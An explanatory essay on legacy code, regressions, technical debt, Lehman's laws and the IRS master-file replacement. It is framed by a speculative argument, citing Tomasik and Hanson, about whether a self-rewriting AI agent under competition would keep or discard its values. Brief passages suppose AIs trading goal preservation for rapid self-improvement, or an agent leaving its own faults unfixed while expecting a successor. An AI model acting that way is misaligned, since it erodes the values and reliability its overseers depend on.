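# Legacy code, regression risk and why large software systems stay unoptimized

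## Legacy code, regressions and the argument about self-rewriting agents

Legacy code is software still in use that its current maintainers did not write, do not fully understand or cannot safely change. Banks, airlines and tax offices all depend on it. Much of it is slower or more complicated than it needs to be. The people in charge often know this but leave it alone, because changing it takes work and can break something that has run without trouble for years.

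Unoptimized legacy code is a practical maintenance matter for software engineers, but it also bears on the more speculative question of what an artificial agent would do if it could rewrite its own program. It gives some reason to doubt that such an agent, under pressure from rivals, would remove everything that did not help it win, including any values that had no competitive use. The strength of that reason depends on why engineers leave bad code alone and whether their reasons would still hold for an agent rewriting itself.

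### The terms, on one small program

A water company with 200,000 customers might print its bills with a program of a few thousand lines, written by an engineer who has since retired. Every month the program subtracts each customer's last meter reading from the new one, multiplies the difference by a price and prints the result. It does the multiplication in three places, for houses, shops and farms, because someone copied the original lines when the company took on shops and farms. It also contains an unexplained instruction to add 100,000 whenever the new reading is lower than the old one.

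The odd instruction is there because the company's old mechanical meters have five dials, which return to zero after 99,999. A customer whose meter went from 99,950 to 00,030 has used 80 units, and the instruction calculates this correctly. Suppose a new programmer, who has only seen digital meters, takes the line for a leftover and deletes it. Nearly every bill stays the same, but the customer whose dials returned to zero gets a bill for minus 99,920 units. This is a *regression*, something that worked before a change and fails after it. Nobody thought to check the bills for old meters because the change wasn't meant to affect them.

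A *regression test* is a test that programmers rerun after each change to check whether the program still behaves as it did before. The water company could keep a file of past readings and their correct bills, run every new version of the program on those readings, and compare the results with the correct bills. The test catches only errors that affect readings in the file, so if the file contains no meter that passed zero, the faulty version will pass the test and fail in use.

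*Refactoring* means changing the structure of code with the intention of keeping its behaviour the same. Merging the three copies of the price calculation into one would be a refactoring, and the next price change would then need one edit instead of three. The extra edits are a small example of technical debt, the future work that a quicker design creates. The merge could still change behaviour by accident, because the farm copy may differ from the other two in some detail that a past programmer put there on purpose.

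*Rollback* means returning to the version in use before a change. If the March version prints wrong bills, the company can reinstall the February version. That repairs the program, but the wrong bills have already been sent, and the February version may be unable to read any readings that the March version saved in a new format.

*Slack* is the room a system has for features that do not help it compete but that competition has not removed. The water company has no rival in its district, so it keeps its slow code because it loses no customers when a billing run takes all night instead of ten minutes.

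Slack shelters waste, but it can also allow improvements that take several steps to evolve. In *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the blogger Scott Alexander takes the term from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and treats slack as the opposite of total competition. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye needs three parts, evolved in order. An animal needs 1% more food for each part it has, and no part is useful without the other two. Under total competition, an animal with one part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so eyes never appear. With weaker competition, some one-part animals survive long enough to have two-part descendants, and eventually a sighted animal outcompetes the rest. Eyes would not spread without any competition either, so an intermediate level works best.

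The water company could be in the same position. A safe way to merge the three copies is to run the old and new versions side by side for some months and compare the bills, but a company with no money to spare cannot pay for both. Hard competition may therefore keep a bad design in place. The analogy is limited because an engineer, unlike Alexander's blindly mutating animals, can see the better design in advance and borrow the money to reach it.

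### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument about self-rewriting agents runs as follows.

1. Competition rewards agents that remove whatever does not help them compete.
2. An agent able to rewrite itself could remove such parts deliberately, without waiting for rivals to displace it.
3. Large engineered systems nevertheless keep many inefficient parts, because changes are costly and risky.
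4. A complex agent would be a large engineered system, so it may keep many of its own inefficient parts.
5. Its values may be among the parts it keeps.

The economist Robin Hanson and the essayist Brian Tomasik, who writes about the long-run future and reducing suffering, come close to this argument, but neither puts it in this form or takes the last step.

Step 1 appears in Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). He calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning by-products of evolution that selection did not favour for their own usefulness. He thinks most art, science and social norms are roughly of this kind, and he expects humane concern for the powerless to fade if fierce competition for resources returns. But he also takes seriously a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that cares about the far future has reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever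 it wants to do with them later. A far-sighted altruist will therefore compete about as hard as a far-sighted egoist, which leaves less difference between them for selection to act on. Tomasik thinks some altruism would persist among strategic agents, but much of today's altruism, which rests on inherited emotion, would disappear.

He also supplies most of step 2. The same essay points out that intelligence can bypass trial and error. For example, calculus shows directly that 2 + x − x² is highest at x = ½, so there is no need to try one value after another. Tomasik writes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that goals are much easier to edit in a computer system than in a human brain, so any pressure to change them should take effect relatively quickly.

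Both writers state versions of step 3. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, argues that systems with many interrelated parts, such as firms, organisms and large programs, decay as they adapt, because adaptation rarely leaves behind replaceable modules. Software designers refactor to slow the decay. Some report having stopped it, but he says this happens mostly in systems that are small and simple, have stable surroundings, or received an extravagant amount of redesign. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, observes that start-ups can innovate faster than big companies partly because they have less legacy software, and that radical changes are harder in big systems than in small ones. Both accounts are general impressions, offered without measurements. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes Hanson's version. He agrees that changes cause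 more trouble in complex projects but argues that programmers have learned to cope.

Their purposes start to differ from the argument's at step 4. Tomasik applies the point about big systems to a self-improving AI, but infers that it would improve slowly. He suggests that such an AI could set up "virtual startups" inside itself to try out radical designs, but would still need time to prove them and move its old systems across. Hanson argues against the idea of a superintelligence that improves itself without limit.

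Step 5 is a reconstruction, and both men are inclined to doubt it. Overcoming Bias lists preserving its values among the powers that people too readily grant an imagined superintelligence because they have thought too little about decay. Tomasik calls the prospects for lasting goal preservation very unclear and leans towards thinking it hard. Their doubts expose a gap between steps 3 and 5. Even if a system is hard to improve, people may keep trying and break its old contents in the attempt. For values to survive in the way step 5 needs, the agent has to consider a possible change and reject it.

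### When a single change is worth making

A simple rule covers the case of one change considered by itself. Make the change if the expected saving exceeds the work plus the probability of a serious regression times the cost of that regression. With S for the saving, W for the work, p for the probability and L for the loss if things go wrong, the condition is

S > W + p × L.

Merging the water company's three price calculations would take 40 days of staff time and save 100 days of maintenance over the coming years. It would also carry a 5% chance of sending out a month of wrong bills, and the refunds, complaints and corrections would take 2,000 days. That risk adds an expected 100 days to the 40 days of work. The total of 140 is more than the 100 saved, so the company leaves the code alone. If regression tests cut the chance of failure to 1%, the risk adds only 20 days, the total falls to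 60, and the company goes ahead with the merger.

| Situation | Work | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected cost | Decision (saving: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40 | 5% | 2,000 | 140 | Leave it |
| With tests | 40 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 | Go ahead |
| No tests, quick rollback | 40 | 5% | 200 | 50 | Go ahead |

The code is equally ugly in all three rows and takes the same work to clean. The decision changes with the company's ability to catch or undo a mistake. The break-even probability is (100 − 40) / 2,000, or 3%, and a programmer would have to know the program well to say with confidence whether the risk of a given change is above or below that.

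Tests cost something too. If the company has no file of past readings and needs 30 days to build one, the total rises from 60 days to 90 and the merger is still just worth doing. At 50 days it is not, at least for this change taken alone. But the file will serve for the next change and the one after, so a company that judges each clean-up separately can go on refusing to build tests that would pay for themselves over ten clean-ups. (Repeated changes also bring repeated risks, which the rule for a single change leaves out.)

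The bottom row of the table looks promising for an artificial agent. Tomasik notes that humans can't copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier brain state, and that goal preservation might become easier for minds that can be copied. An agent could test a change on a copy or keep its old version in reserve. But rollback helps only if someone recognizes the failure. Tomasik quotes an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in which an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would inspect itself and find nothing to repair, so the old version or an outsider has to check for regressions in values.

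Competition can also reward companies for breaking the rule. Suppose twenty companies all face the untested merger and all go ahead. On average, nineteen finish 60 days better off and one finishes 1,940 days worse off. That is a loss of 40 days per company, which is why going ahead breaks the rule. Yet nineteen of the twenty are now ahead of any rival that held back. Where the rewards go to whoever is in front, the winners will mostly be companies that took the risk and were lucky. Tomasik, citing Caspar Oesterheld, has a similar worry that several advanced AIs in competition may face pressure to improve themselves quickly, even if that makes goal preservation less reliable.

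### Three reasons for leaving a part alone

Old code can survive because changing it would gain little, because the risk is high, or because nobody knows what it does. These reasons look alike from outside, and the water company's program could easily contain all three. Say it sorts the customer list twice, wasting four seconds a night. Removing the extra sort would be safe but would save almost nothing. The three price calculations are a nuisance, and everyone understands them, but merging them without tests is too dangerous. With the instruction to add 100,000, a programmer who does not know about the five dials cannot put a figure on p. If p could be anywhere between 0.5% and 10%, the expected total for a 40-day job with a 2,000-day failure is between 50 and 240 days, which is too wide a range for the rule to settle whether to do the job. The advice known as Chesterton's fence applies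 here, which is not to remove a thing until you know why someone put it there.

The distinction matters because the three reasons would not apply equally to a more capable agent. Cheap, fast labour reduces W, and close competition makes even a four-second saving worthwhile, so the agent would probably eliminate trivial waste first. Better tests and quicker rollback would reduce the risk of making changes. Only study can overcome ignorance, and it is an open question how far an agent could understand its own workings.

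Values could fall under any of the three. A far-sighted agent of the kind Christiano describes is hindered little by its values while it competes, because they mostly govern how it uses what it wins. Deleting them would gain it almost nothing, so they could survive for that reason even if complex systems were easy to change.

Whether values that put an agent at a competitive disadvantage last depends heavily on where they sit in the system. Hanson, in passages that Tomasik quotes, considers AIs with "protected values", whose value-coding parts are small, modular, stored in several copies and insulated from changes elsewhere. He thinks such values might drift much less from internal causes, though he still expects competition and outside influence to change them. A compact module is also easy to find and replace, so neither high risk nor ignorance would do much to stop an agent that had a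 competitive reason to replace it. But Hanson also thinks that in larger systems many diverse parts come to influence behavior, and small parts that encode values become hard to isolate. Values spread out like that would be difficult to remove on purpose but easy to alter by accident, since a clean-up almost anywhere in the system could shift them, much as deleting one puzzling line changed the bills of customers with old meters.

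## OS/360 and Lehman's laws of software evolution

The rule for a single change takes the work and the risk of failure as given. In a large program both may rise over the years, because each change can make the next a little harder. Engineers would then leave more and more of an old system alone. An early attempt to measure this began inside IBM in 1969, when Meir Lehman studied how the company could make its programming more effective. The study was confidential and had no effect on how IBM wrote software, but *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) credits it with starting a field of research.

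### The OS/360 records

Lehman's main evidence came from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframe computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) recalls that it came out late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. He takes the blame for most of its flaws, which he dates to the design work of 1964 and 1965. IBM went on to issue more than twenty releases, which corrected faults, supported new hardware and added functions.

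Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, had 21 sets of observations from these releases. For each release they knew the size of the system in modules, the units of code that made it up, and how many modules the programmers had *handled*, or worked on. The numbers jumped about from one release to the next, but the long-run trends were smooth. The system grew by about 200 modules per release. The programmers handled about 11 modules a day for most of its life, although their tools, methods and staffing changed a good deal. Meanwhile the share of the system that they handled in each release kept rising, roughly along the curve

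share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012 × R²,

where R is the number of the release. The curve gives about 14% at the first release, 26% at the tenth and 67% at the twenty-first. These are points on a fitted line, and the real values lay well off it for most releases up to the fourteenth.

Together, the three trends show how much the work per release grew. At release 5, the fitted size is 1,760 modules and the share handled is 17%, so the programmers would handle about 300 modules, which takes 27 days at 11 a day. At release 20, the size is 4,760 modules and the share is 62%, which makes about 2,950 modules and 268 days. The days are only a rough guide because releases overlapped, but the intervals between releases did lengthen. Both releases would add about 200 modules, so the number handled for each module added rose from one and a half at release 5 to about fifteen at release 20.

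Belady and Lehman measured complexity by the share of modules handled, a measure they called "clearly inadequate". A release that corrects hundreds of small faults will touch more modules than one that corrects ten, even if the program's structure is sound. Steady net growth suggests that later releases didn't simply contain more new code, but it doesn't rule out that they contained more repairs.

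The records also suggest a limit on how fast the system could safely grow. Only three releases added much more than 400 modules. The first needed an unplanned clean-up release straight afterwards. The other two were late and their performance was disappointing, and after release 20 the system split into at least two systems. Three cases are not many, but the limit stayed about the same for almost a decade.

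### From three laws to eight

Lehman stated three laws in his inaugural lecture at Imperial College London in 1974. He had five by 1978 and eight by 1996.

| Law | First stated | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | 1974 | People must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory to use |
| II. Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex and harder to change, unless someone works to prevent it |
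| III. Self-regulation | 1974 | Growth speeds up and slows down around a steady long-term trend |
| IV. Conservation of organizational stability | 1978 | An organization does about the same amount of work on a program per month throughout its life |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | A program can grow only as fast as people can keep up with what is in it |
| VI. Continuing growth | 1996 | People must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied |
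| VII. Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to fall unless people adapt the program to changes around it |
| VIII. Feedback system | 1996 | Users, programmers and managers react to the program and to one another, and these reactions steer its development |

"Law" is a strong word for these regularities. Lehman (1979) thought they were closer to the laws of biology or modern physics than to those of economics. But the original version was based on a single operating system, with some later support from a smaller one and from a group of programmers outside IBM. The wording also changed over time. The fifth law was a limit on safe growth per release in 1978, and in 1980 it became a claim that the amount of change per release stays constant. Herraiz and colleagues found that Lehman revised the laws to keep up with new ways of developing software, not in response to contrary results. He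 also rejected amendments that other researchers proposed.

### Why complexity would rise

The second law is the most relevant to why old code stays as it is. If it is right, an improvement worth making in a program's second year might not be worth making in its twentieth, because it would take more work and carry more risk.

Lehman (1980) explains the mechanism by contrasting software with hardware. A manufacturer makes a major change to a machine by redesigning it and building a new model. Programmers usually add the new capability on top of the existing structure instead of redesigning the whole. The telephone switch software studied in *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) is an example. Its designers assumed that each subscriber's telephone stays in one place. When mobile phones arrived, programmers had to fit them into code built on that assumption. Anyone who changes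 that code later must understand both the old assumption and the workarounds.

Belady and Lehman modelled a program in which every round of corrections removes some faults and introduces others. After a few rounds, the program contains faults from the original design, faults introduced while fixing those, faults introduced while fixing the fixes, and so on. The number of such histories doubles with each round, even if the total number of faults stays the same, so a programmer needs to know more and more of the past to repair the program safely. The doubling follows from the model's assumptions, and Belady and Lehman did not count the histories of real faults in OS/360.

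The law makes an exception, "unless work is done". A team can restructure its code, but that leaves less time for new functions. Though sensible, the exception makes the law hard to refute, because a fall in complexity may be the result of such work. A fair test would need a record of how much effort went into restructuring, which release histories seldom contain.

### Which programs the laws cover

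Lehman originally intended his laws only for large programs. But there was no clear line between large and small programs, and programs of similar size could behave quite differently, so in 1980 he stopped classifying programs by size and divided them into three types instead.

An *S-type* program (for "specified") has an exact and fixed specification. A program that places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another is either right or wrong, and it needs no more work once it is right. A *P-type* program ("problem-solving") addresses a problem that people can state exactly but cannot practically solve exactly. The rules of chess are precise, for example, but no computer can search every possible game, so a chess program relies on approximations, and programmers revise it as they find better ones. An *E-type* program ("evolutionary") does a job in the human world, such as billing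 customers or running an office. That job changes, partly because people who have the program start to want new things from it.

The laws cover only E-type programs. An S-type program has no reason to evolve. A P-type program evolves only occasionally, when someone understands the problem better, and lacks the steady pressure from users that Lehman thought drove evolution.

Real programs can be hard to classify. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) considered glibc, a library of basic functions that many other programs use. It mostly implements published standards, which suggests P-type, but they classified it as E-type because the standards and the machines it had to support changed so much over the years. They point out that the developers of the Linux operating system were unhappy enough with glibc in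 1992 to start maintaining their own copy, and returned to the original only once it had been changed to meet their needs.

By the same reasoning, a deployed AI agent is mostly E-type. Its scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a language model its prompts, tools and working loop, has to follow changes in websites, file formats and users' demands. If the agent has competitors, their improvements also change its environment, so it could not simply choose to stay unchanged. The laws apply less clearly to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, because nobody wrote them as modules and the measurements on OS/360 have no obvious equivalent for them.

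An E-type system can also contain parts that behave like S-type programs. The water company has had to adapt its billing program to new customers and prices, but has not had to change how the program subtracts. An agent's values might be partly like this. "Do not cheat customers" could stand unchanged for decades, but the code or learned judgement that recognizes a customer, or a case of cheating, would need updates for new products and new tricks. Each update could change what the value means in practice.

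Some of the laws may also depend on who does the maintenance. The fifth is based on how quickly people can relearn a program after a release. An agent that could reread all of its own code before every change might have a much higher limit, though reading the code wouldn't guarantee that it understood the code's effects.

### Nine open-source programs

For decades researchers could test the laws only on figures that companies agreed to release. Open-source projects publish their code and its history, which made much larger tests possible. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) examined nine such programs, including the mail server Sendmail, the database SQLite and the file server Samba. It covered 705 releases over a combined 108 years of history and tested every law, using several measures for most of them.

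Only continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs. No program kept the constant rate of work that the fourth law requires, and none showed the growth pattern of the fifth. Bugs per line of code fell in every program, contrary to the seventh law. Bug counts are an unreliable measure of quality because programs with more users get more bug reports, but that bias would make quality look worse over time, and these programs seemed to improve. Self-regulation held for eight of the nine programs on each measure. The feedback law held for as many as nine programs or as few as one, depending on the formula.

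Neamtiu and colleagues tested the second law by measuring complexity in five ways. One measure, *cyclomatic complexity*, counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which increase with every "if" and loop. Another, *common coupling*, counts the links between modules that share the same data, where a change in one module can disturb another.

| Measure of complexity | Programs (of nine) in which it rose |
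|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, total | 9 |
| Common coupling, total | 9 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, divided by possible pairs of modules | 3 |
| Average number of calls per function | 2 |
| Common coupling, divided by possible pairs of modules | 1 |

The totals rise almost automatically, because a program with more code has more branches and more links. Dividing by the number of possible pairs of modules creates the opposite bias, because a program with N modules has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows much faster than the program itself. Samba went from 2 modules to 479, so its possible pairs went from 1 to 114,481. Its coupling would have had to grow more than a hundred-thousandfold for the adjusted figure to rise. Adjusted coupling rose only in Quagga, a set of routing programs that had barely grown, from 45 modules to 52.

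Neither kind of measure tells a maintainer whether the next change will be harder than the last. A programmer altering Samba needs to know how many connections she has to check, and the total is a closer guide to that than the number of unconnected pairs among Samba's 114,481. But the total hardly matters if she can work inside one small, self-contained module. Average calls per function is perhaps the fairest of the five measures for her purposes, and it fell clearly in five programs and rose in two.

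The study also found that changes were concentrated in a small fraction of the code. Programmers altered the inside of a function about ten times as often as its interface, the part through which other code uses it. Additions outnumbered deletions, which fits Lehman's picture of new capability laid over old structure. Much of a growing program can therefore stay as it was while a few parts change constantly. Large deletions did happen, as when the developers of BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, rewrote two of its components and the program shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 in one release. But programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity, and when it fell, it was usually a by-product of a larger redesign.

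### Linux and the growing team

The best-known challenge to the second law came from a study of Linux that Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu published in 2000. They examined 96 releases of its kernel, the central part of the operating system, from 1994 to 2000. In that time the kernel grew from about 200,000 lines to more than two million, and its growth was accelerating, when it should have been slowing if complexity makes every addition harder.

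Lehman and his colleagues called Linux an anomaly and objected to counting lines of code, since programmers can write the same function in few lines or many. Herraiz and colleagues give the objection little weight, because later work on thousands of programs found the two kinds of size measure comparable. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson returned to Linux in 2010 with more detailed data. They found that growth had been linear since release 2.5, and that the earlier acceleration, examined more closely, was a series of straight segments. They still rejected the second law for Linux, because the average complexity of its functions was falling. Many small new functions had lowered the average without making the old ones simpler.

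A larger survey by Stefan Koch supports the early Linux result. Koch fitted growth curves to 8,621 open-source projects and found that growth accelerated in about 40% of them, usually large ones with many contributors. Most of the rest grew steadily or slowed down, as the laws predict. But two-thirds of the sample had a single developer, and an abandoned project has the same growth curve as one slowed by complexity.

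Herraiz and colleagues conclude that the laws of continuing change and continuing growth are well supported. They regard the other laws as unverified, though not clearly false, and note that many open-source studies contradict the second. Fernandez-Ramil, Lozano and colleagues had already suggested in *Empirical Studies of Open Source Evolution* (2008) that the laws might need partial revision for open-source software. Later papers also disagree about what a 1982 study by M. J. Lawrence found. Herraiz and colleagues say it confirmed the second law, but Neamtiu and colleagues report that it found little support for any law except the first.

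Herraiz and colleagues also say the data show that later changes are no more difficult than earlier ones, but growth curves cannot establish this. Successful open-source projects attract developers, and a project whose workforce doubles can grow faster even if each person finds the work harder. Separating the effect of a larger workforce from that of harder work would require data on the hours spent on each change. Neamtiu and colleagues, for instance, measured the output of whole projects, not individual developers.

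The environment in which a program is developed may also affect how it evolves. In a 1988 dissertation that Herraiz and colleagues describe, Shamim Pirzada compared three branches of the Unix operating system. Growth slowed in the commercial branch as its complexity increased, as Lehman would have expected, but stayed rapid in the research branch and accelerated in the academic branch. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration. If he was right, competition can reduce efficiency, as the argument about slack suggests, because a team under pressure to deliver has no time to restructure. But he studied only one family of programs, and the branches also differed in purpose and staff.

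### A telephone switch, change by change

Eick and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty directly. They had the complete change history of a telephone switching system that was more than fifteen years old and had about 100 million lines of source code. Over 10,000 developers had worked on it. Its developers agreed almost unanimously that the code was getting worse. The published results come from one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files. Eick and colleagues define code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result.

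Their clearest result is that the chance of a change touching more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996, though the large majority of changes still touched only one. This measure avoids the main weakness of the OS/360 measure because it looks at individual changes and does not depend on how much work goes into a release. The rise is statistically solid, but Eick and colleagues say some of it may reflect the subsystem's growth. A reorganization may also have contributed. One group switched from assigning each developer certain modules to assigning each developer certain features, and a developer in charge of a feature has more reason to edit several files at once.

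Eick and colleagues also mapped which modules programmers tended to change together. In 1988 the modules formed two distinct clusters, and a programmer working in one could mostly ignore the other. By their measure, the distance between the clusters fell from 6.4 in 1988 to 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996, by which time the clusters were no longer visible on the map. This looks like a breakdown of the original design, but most of the drop came in 1989, when multi-file changes were rarest, so the two signs of decay did not worsen together.

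There is less evidence on effort. Data on working hours existed for only 54 features, such as call waiting. Features that required changes to more files tended to take more work, but the fitted model explained only 38% of the variation, and Eick and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Their findings on faults make the best case for leaving old code alone. These findings draw on *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998), in which Graves, Karr and colleagues tried to predict where faults would appear in part of the same system over two years. The best predictor was the record of past changes, with large and recent ones counting most. The weight of a change fell by slightly more than half each year. Adding a module's size or complexity to a model that included this record did not improve the predictions. In a simpler model, code that was a year older than otherwise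 similar code had about a third fewer faults.

Age itself may not be why old code has fewer faults. Programmers replace parts that fail and keep those that work, so the old code in any system is what has caused the least trouble. Either way, an engineer who replaces an old module that rarely fails with new code should expect more faults for the first few years.

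## Technical debt in the US tax authority's master file

Old code that rarely fails can still carry technical debt if every change near it takes longer than it should. Ward Cunningham, an American programmer, introduced the debt metaphor in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large financial program. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalls that he wanted to explain his team's refactoring of the program.

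In this comparison, a team that releases code before it is quite right borrows time. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra work the code causes each year until it is fixed. For the water company, the principal on its three price calculations is the 40 days it would take to merge them, and the interest includes two extra edits at every price change. Cunningham did not object to small debts that a team soon repaid, but he warned that large ones could bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

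Technical debt differs from a loan in several ways. A borrower can look up what he owes, but a programmer who does not understand a piece of code can only guess how much work it will take to repair. Interest on a loan accrues every year, while bad code takes up maintainers' time only when they have to work on or near it. Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers concentrate their changes in a small fraction of the code, which means that much of the ugly code in a large program may take up almost none of their time. Retiring the program also eliminates the debt. And unlike paying off a loan, repairing code can cause a regression.

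The word "debt" also suggests that someone chose to borrow, which isn't true of all code that is hard to change. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces much technical debt to a conflict between good engineering practice and other pressures. But the designers of the telephone switch took no shortcut when they assumed that a telephone stays in one place. Their code became hard to change because that assumption later stopped being true.

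### How long a repair has to pay for itself

Suppose a repair takes 200 days of work and then saves 50 days a year. A day saved later is worth less than a day spent now, because the staff could be doing something else useful in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10%, a day saved a year from now counts as 0.91 of a day, and a day saved two years from now as 0.83. If the program will last another n years, the whole saving is worth

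50 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.1 days.

| Years until the program retires | Value of the saving, in days | Decision (cost: 200 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 158 | Refuse |
| 5 | 190 | Refuse |
| 6 | 218 | Repair |
| 10 | 307 | Repair |
| 20 | 426 | Repair |

The decision depends on how long the program will last, which managers have to guess. Suppose they always expect a replacement in five years. Each year they value the saving from the repair at 190 days of work, less than the 200 days the repair would take, so they refuse it. After twenty years they have lost 1,000 days of work, although each refusal was correct given the forecast they had at the time.

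They would do better to allow for the forecast being wrong. If there is even a 9% chance that the replacement will take ten years instead of five, the expected saving reaches 200 days and the repair breaks even. But this calculation leaves out the risk of breaking something. Including the 5% chance of a 2,000-day failure from the water company's untested merger raises the expected time spent on the repair to 300 days, which even ten years of savings would barely cover.

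An AI agent that expected a better successor within months would face the same calculation, and could leave its own faults unfixed for as long as it expected to be replaced.

### Sixty years of the Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has been trying since before 2009 to replace the Individual Master File, a program from the 1960s that holds the official record of individual taxpayers' accounts. Its programmers wrote it in COBOL, an early language for business software, and assembly language, which spells out a computer's instructions almost one at a time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that virtually every other IRS system depends on the file's output, directly or indirectly. The IRS uses these systems to collect more than $4.9 trillion a year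 and pay out more than $640 billion in refunds.

The master file processes accounts in batches, one after another, so IRS staff cannot see an account's current state. The IRS is more concerned that few programmers still know the old languages the system is written in.

The IRS abandoned its first replacement for the master file, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), in 2009, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, a piece by the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union. That year it chartered a successor, CADE 2. The agency then changed its plans several times, and GAO found that the target date for replacing selected master file functions slipped from 2014 to 2023.

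In October 2021, the IRS was planning to replace the whole file by 2030. In January 2023, GAO reported in *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* that the agency had suspended six modernization projects, including two essential to the replacement. The IRS had moved the staff to other work, the Press Herald reported, and no longer had a completion date. By September 2024, the project had resumed and was due to finish in fiscal year 2028. The IRS had spent $2 billion on it since 2009.

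In 2021, with about nine years to go, the 200-day repair in the example would have been worth 288 days. In 2024, with four years to go, it would have been worth 158. A manager who believed the official schedule would therefore have approved the repair in 2021 and refused it in 2024. The schedule shows that managers had this incentive, but not that any of them acted on it. Programmers did keep changing the old code because Congress kept changing the tax law.

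### Translating two programs in nine years

The hardest part of the work was translating the master file's two most complex programs from assembly into Java, a widely used modern language. These programs post transactions to taxpayers' accounts and settle what each person owes. The IRS set up the translation project in April 2016 as the Individual Tax Processing Engine. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent auditor inside the Treasury, reported on the project's progress in *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024).

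The new engine's output had to match the old one's, which made the translation a very large refactoring. Testers ran the same data through both versions and compared the results. Some differences came from mistakes in the Java code, and others from faults in the master file's own logic or data, such as inconsistent formats that did no harm in daily use but prevented a match. The IRS accepted a third group as they were, provided further tests found no damage to the systems that used the output. The old program therefore served as the specification for the new one, and the team had to investigate its oddities before deciding which mattered.

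The Java version was also too slow at first. According to an October 2023 briefing, it took 4.6 hours to run, against a limit of three. The team met the limit by giving the engine four partitions of the mainframe instead of two. Code that is easier to maintain may need more computing power, so reducing technical debt can make a program less efficient.

Before running the two systems side by side on live work, the IRS wanted the new engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect. By September 2023 the team could see it would miss this target. In November the IRS's chief information officer agreed to begin the parallel run in April 2024 anyway and keep fixing defects during it. According to an internal briefing, the parallel run would not cover the peak of the filing season, and the team would not fully test the end-of-year cycles before the planned switch in January 2025. The briefing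 also listed the need to keep the old system ready in case the new one failed.

In December the IRS closed the entry for this schedule risk in its tracking system, and the risk disappeared from the quarterly reports to Congress. TIGTA objected that a plan for dealing with a risk does not remove it. The IRS entered a new version of the risk in June 2024.

The IRS put off the switch until after the 2025 filing season, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024), although it estimated that a six-month delay would cost up to $70 million. The delay looks reasonable under the rule for a single change. Waiting was worth $70 million if it removed even a 1% chance of a failure costing $7 billion, and a failure in the middle of the filing season could hold up refunds worth far more than that.

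The new engine has been in production since mid-2025, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Translating the two programs into Java and deploying them took more than nine years. The translation did not by itself give the IRS real-time accounts. A separate project that builds on the new engine is supposed to replace batch processing, but in 2024 it had only begun developing its first functions, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025).

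### The pause and what followed

In March 2025 the IRS paused all its modernization programs while it reconsidered its priorities. It had lost 450 technology employees in February, and in March it placed 48 senior technology employees on leave. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that 27 of those 48 held key management positions or had been hired for their expertise in restructuring. The IRS also closed the office that oversaw its transformation plans. By June it had drafted a framework of nine initiatives to replace 23 programs.

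Later accounts of the master file are hard to reconcile. In January 2026, Bogage reported in the *Washington Post* article *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* that the IRS was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe technology and would look for a shortcut to connect its separate data systems. But the agency's capital plan, which covers work up to March 2026, shows the translation continuing. Programmers had converted several more processing runs to Java, with some help from AI tools in making the new code faster, and more conversions were due in 2026 and 2027. The agency expected to spend $316 million on tax account systems in fiscal year 2026 and $271 million in 2027, compared with $292 million in 2025.

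Both accounts could be true if the IRS gave up the wider overhaul but kept the translation. The capital plan's section on tax accounts gives no date for switching off the old code. In June 2026 GAO was still waiting for details of the new framework.

### The code and the organization

The master file has lasted so long partly for technical reasons. So many systems use its output that the IRS cannot replace it without checking the effects on them. The filing season limits when the IRS can safely switch systems, and new tax laws change the program while engineers are trying to copy it. According to GAO, an internal IRS report warned in December 2025, while the agency was implementing a large new tax law, that critical systems would not be ready when the 2026 filing season opened.

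Lack of money only partly explains why the IRS has yet to replace the master file. Congress gave the agency $79.4 billion in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and had cut this to $37.6 billion by March 2025, but GAO says the cuts did not apply to the $4.8 billion set aside for modernizing business systems. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS planned to spend $338 million on replacing the master file but spent only $267 million. It attributed the difference to changed contracts, unused labour and spending pushed into the next year.

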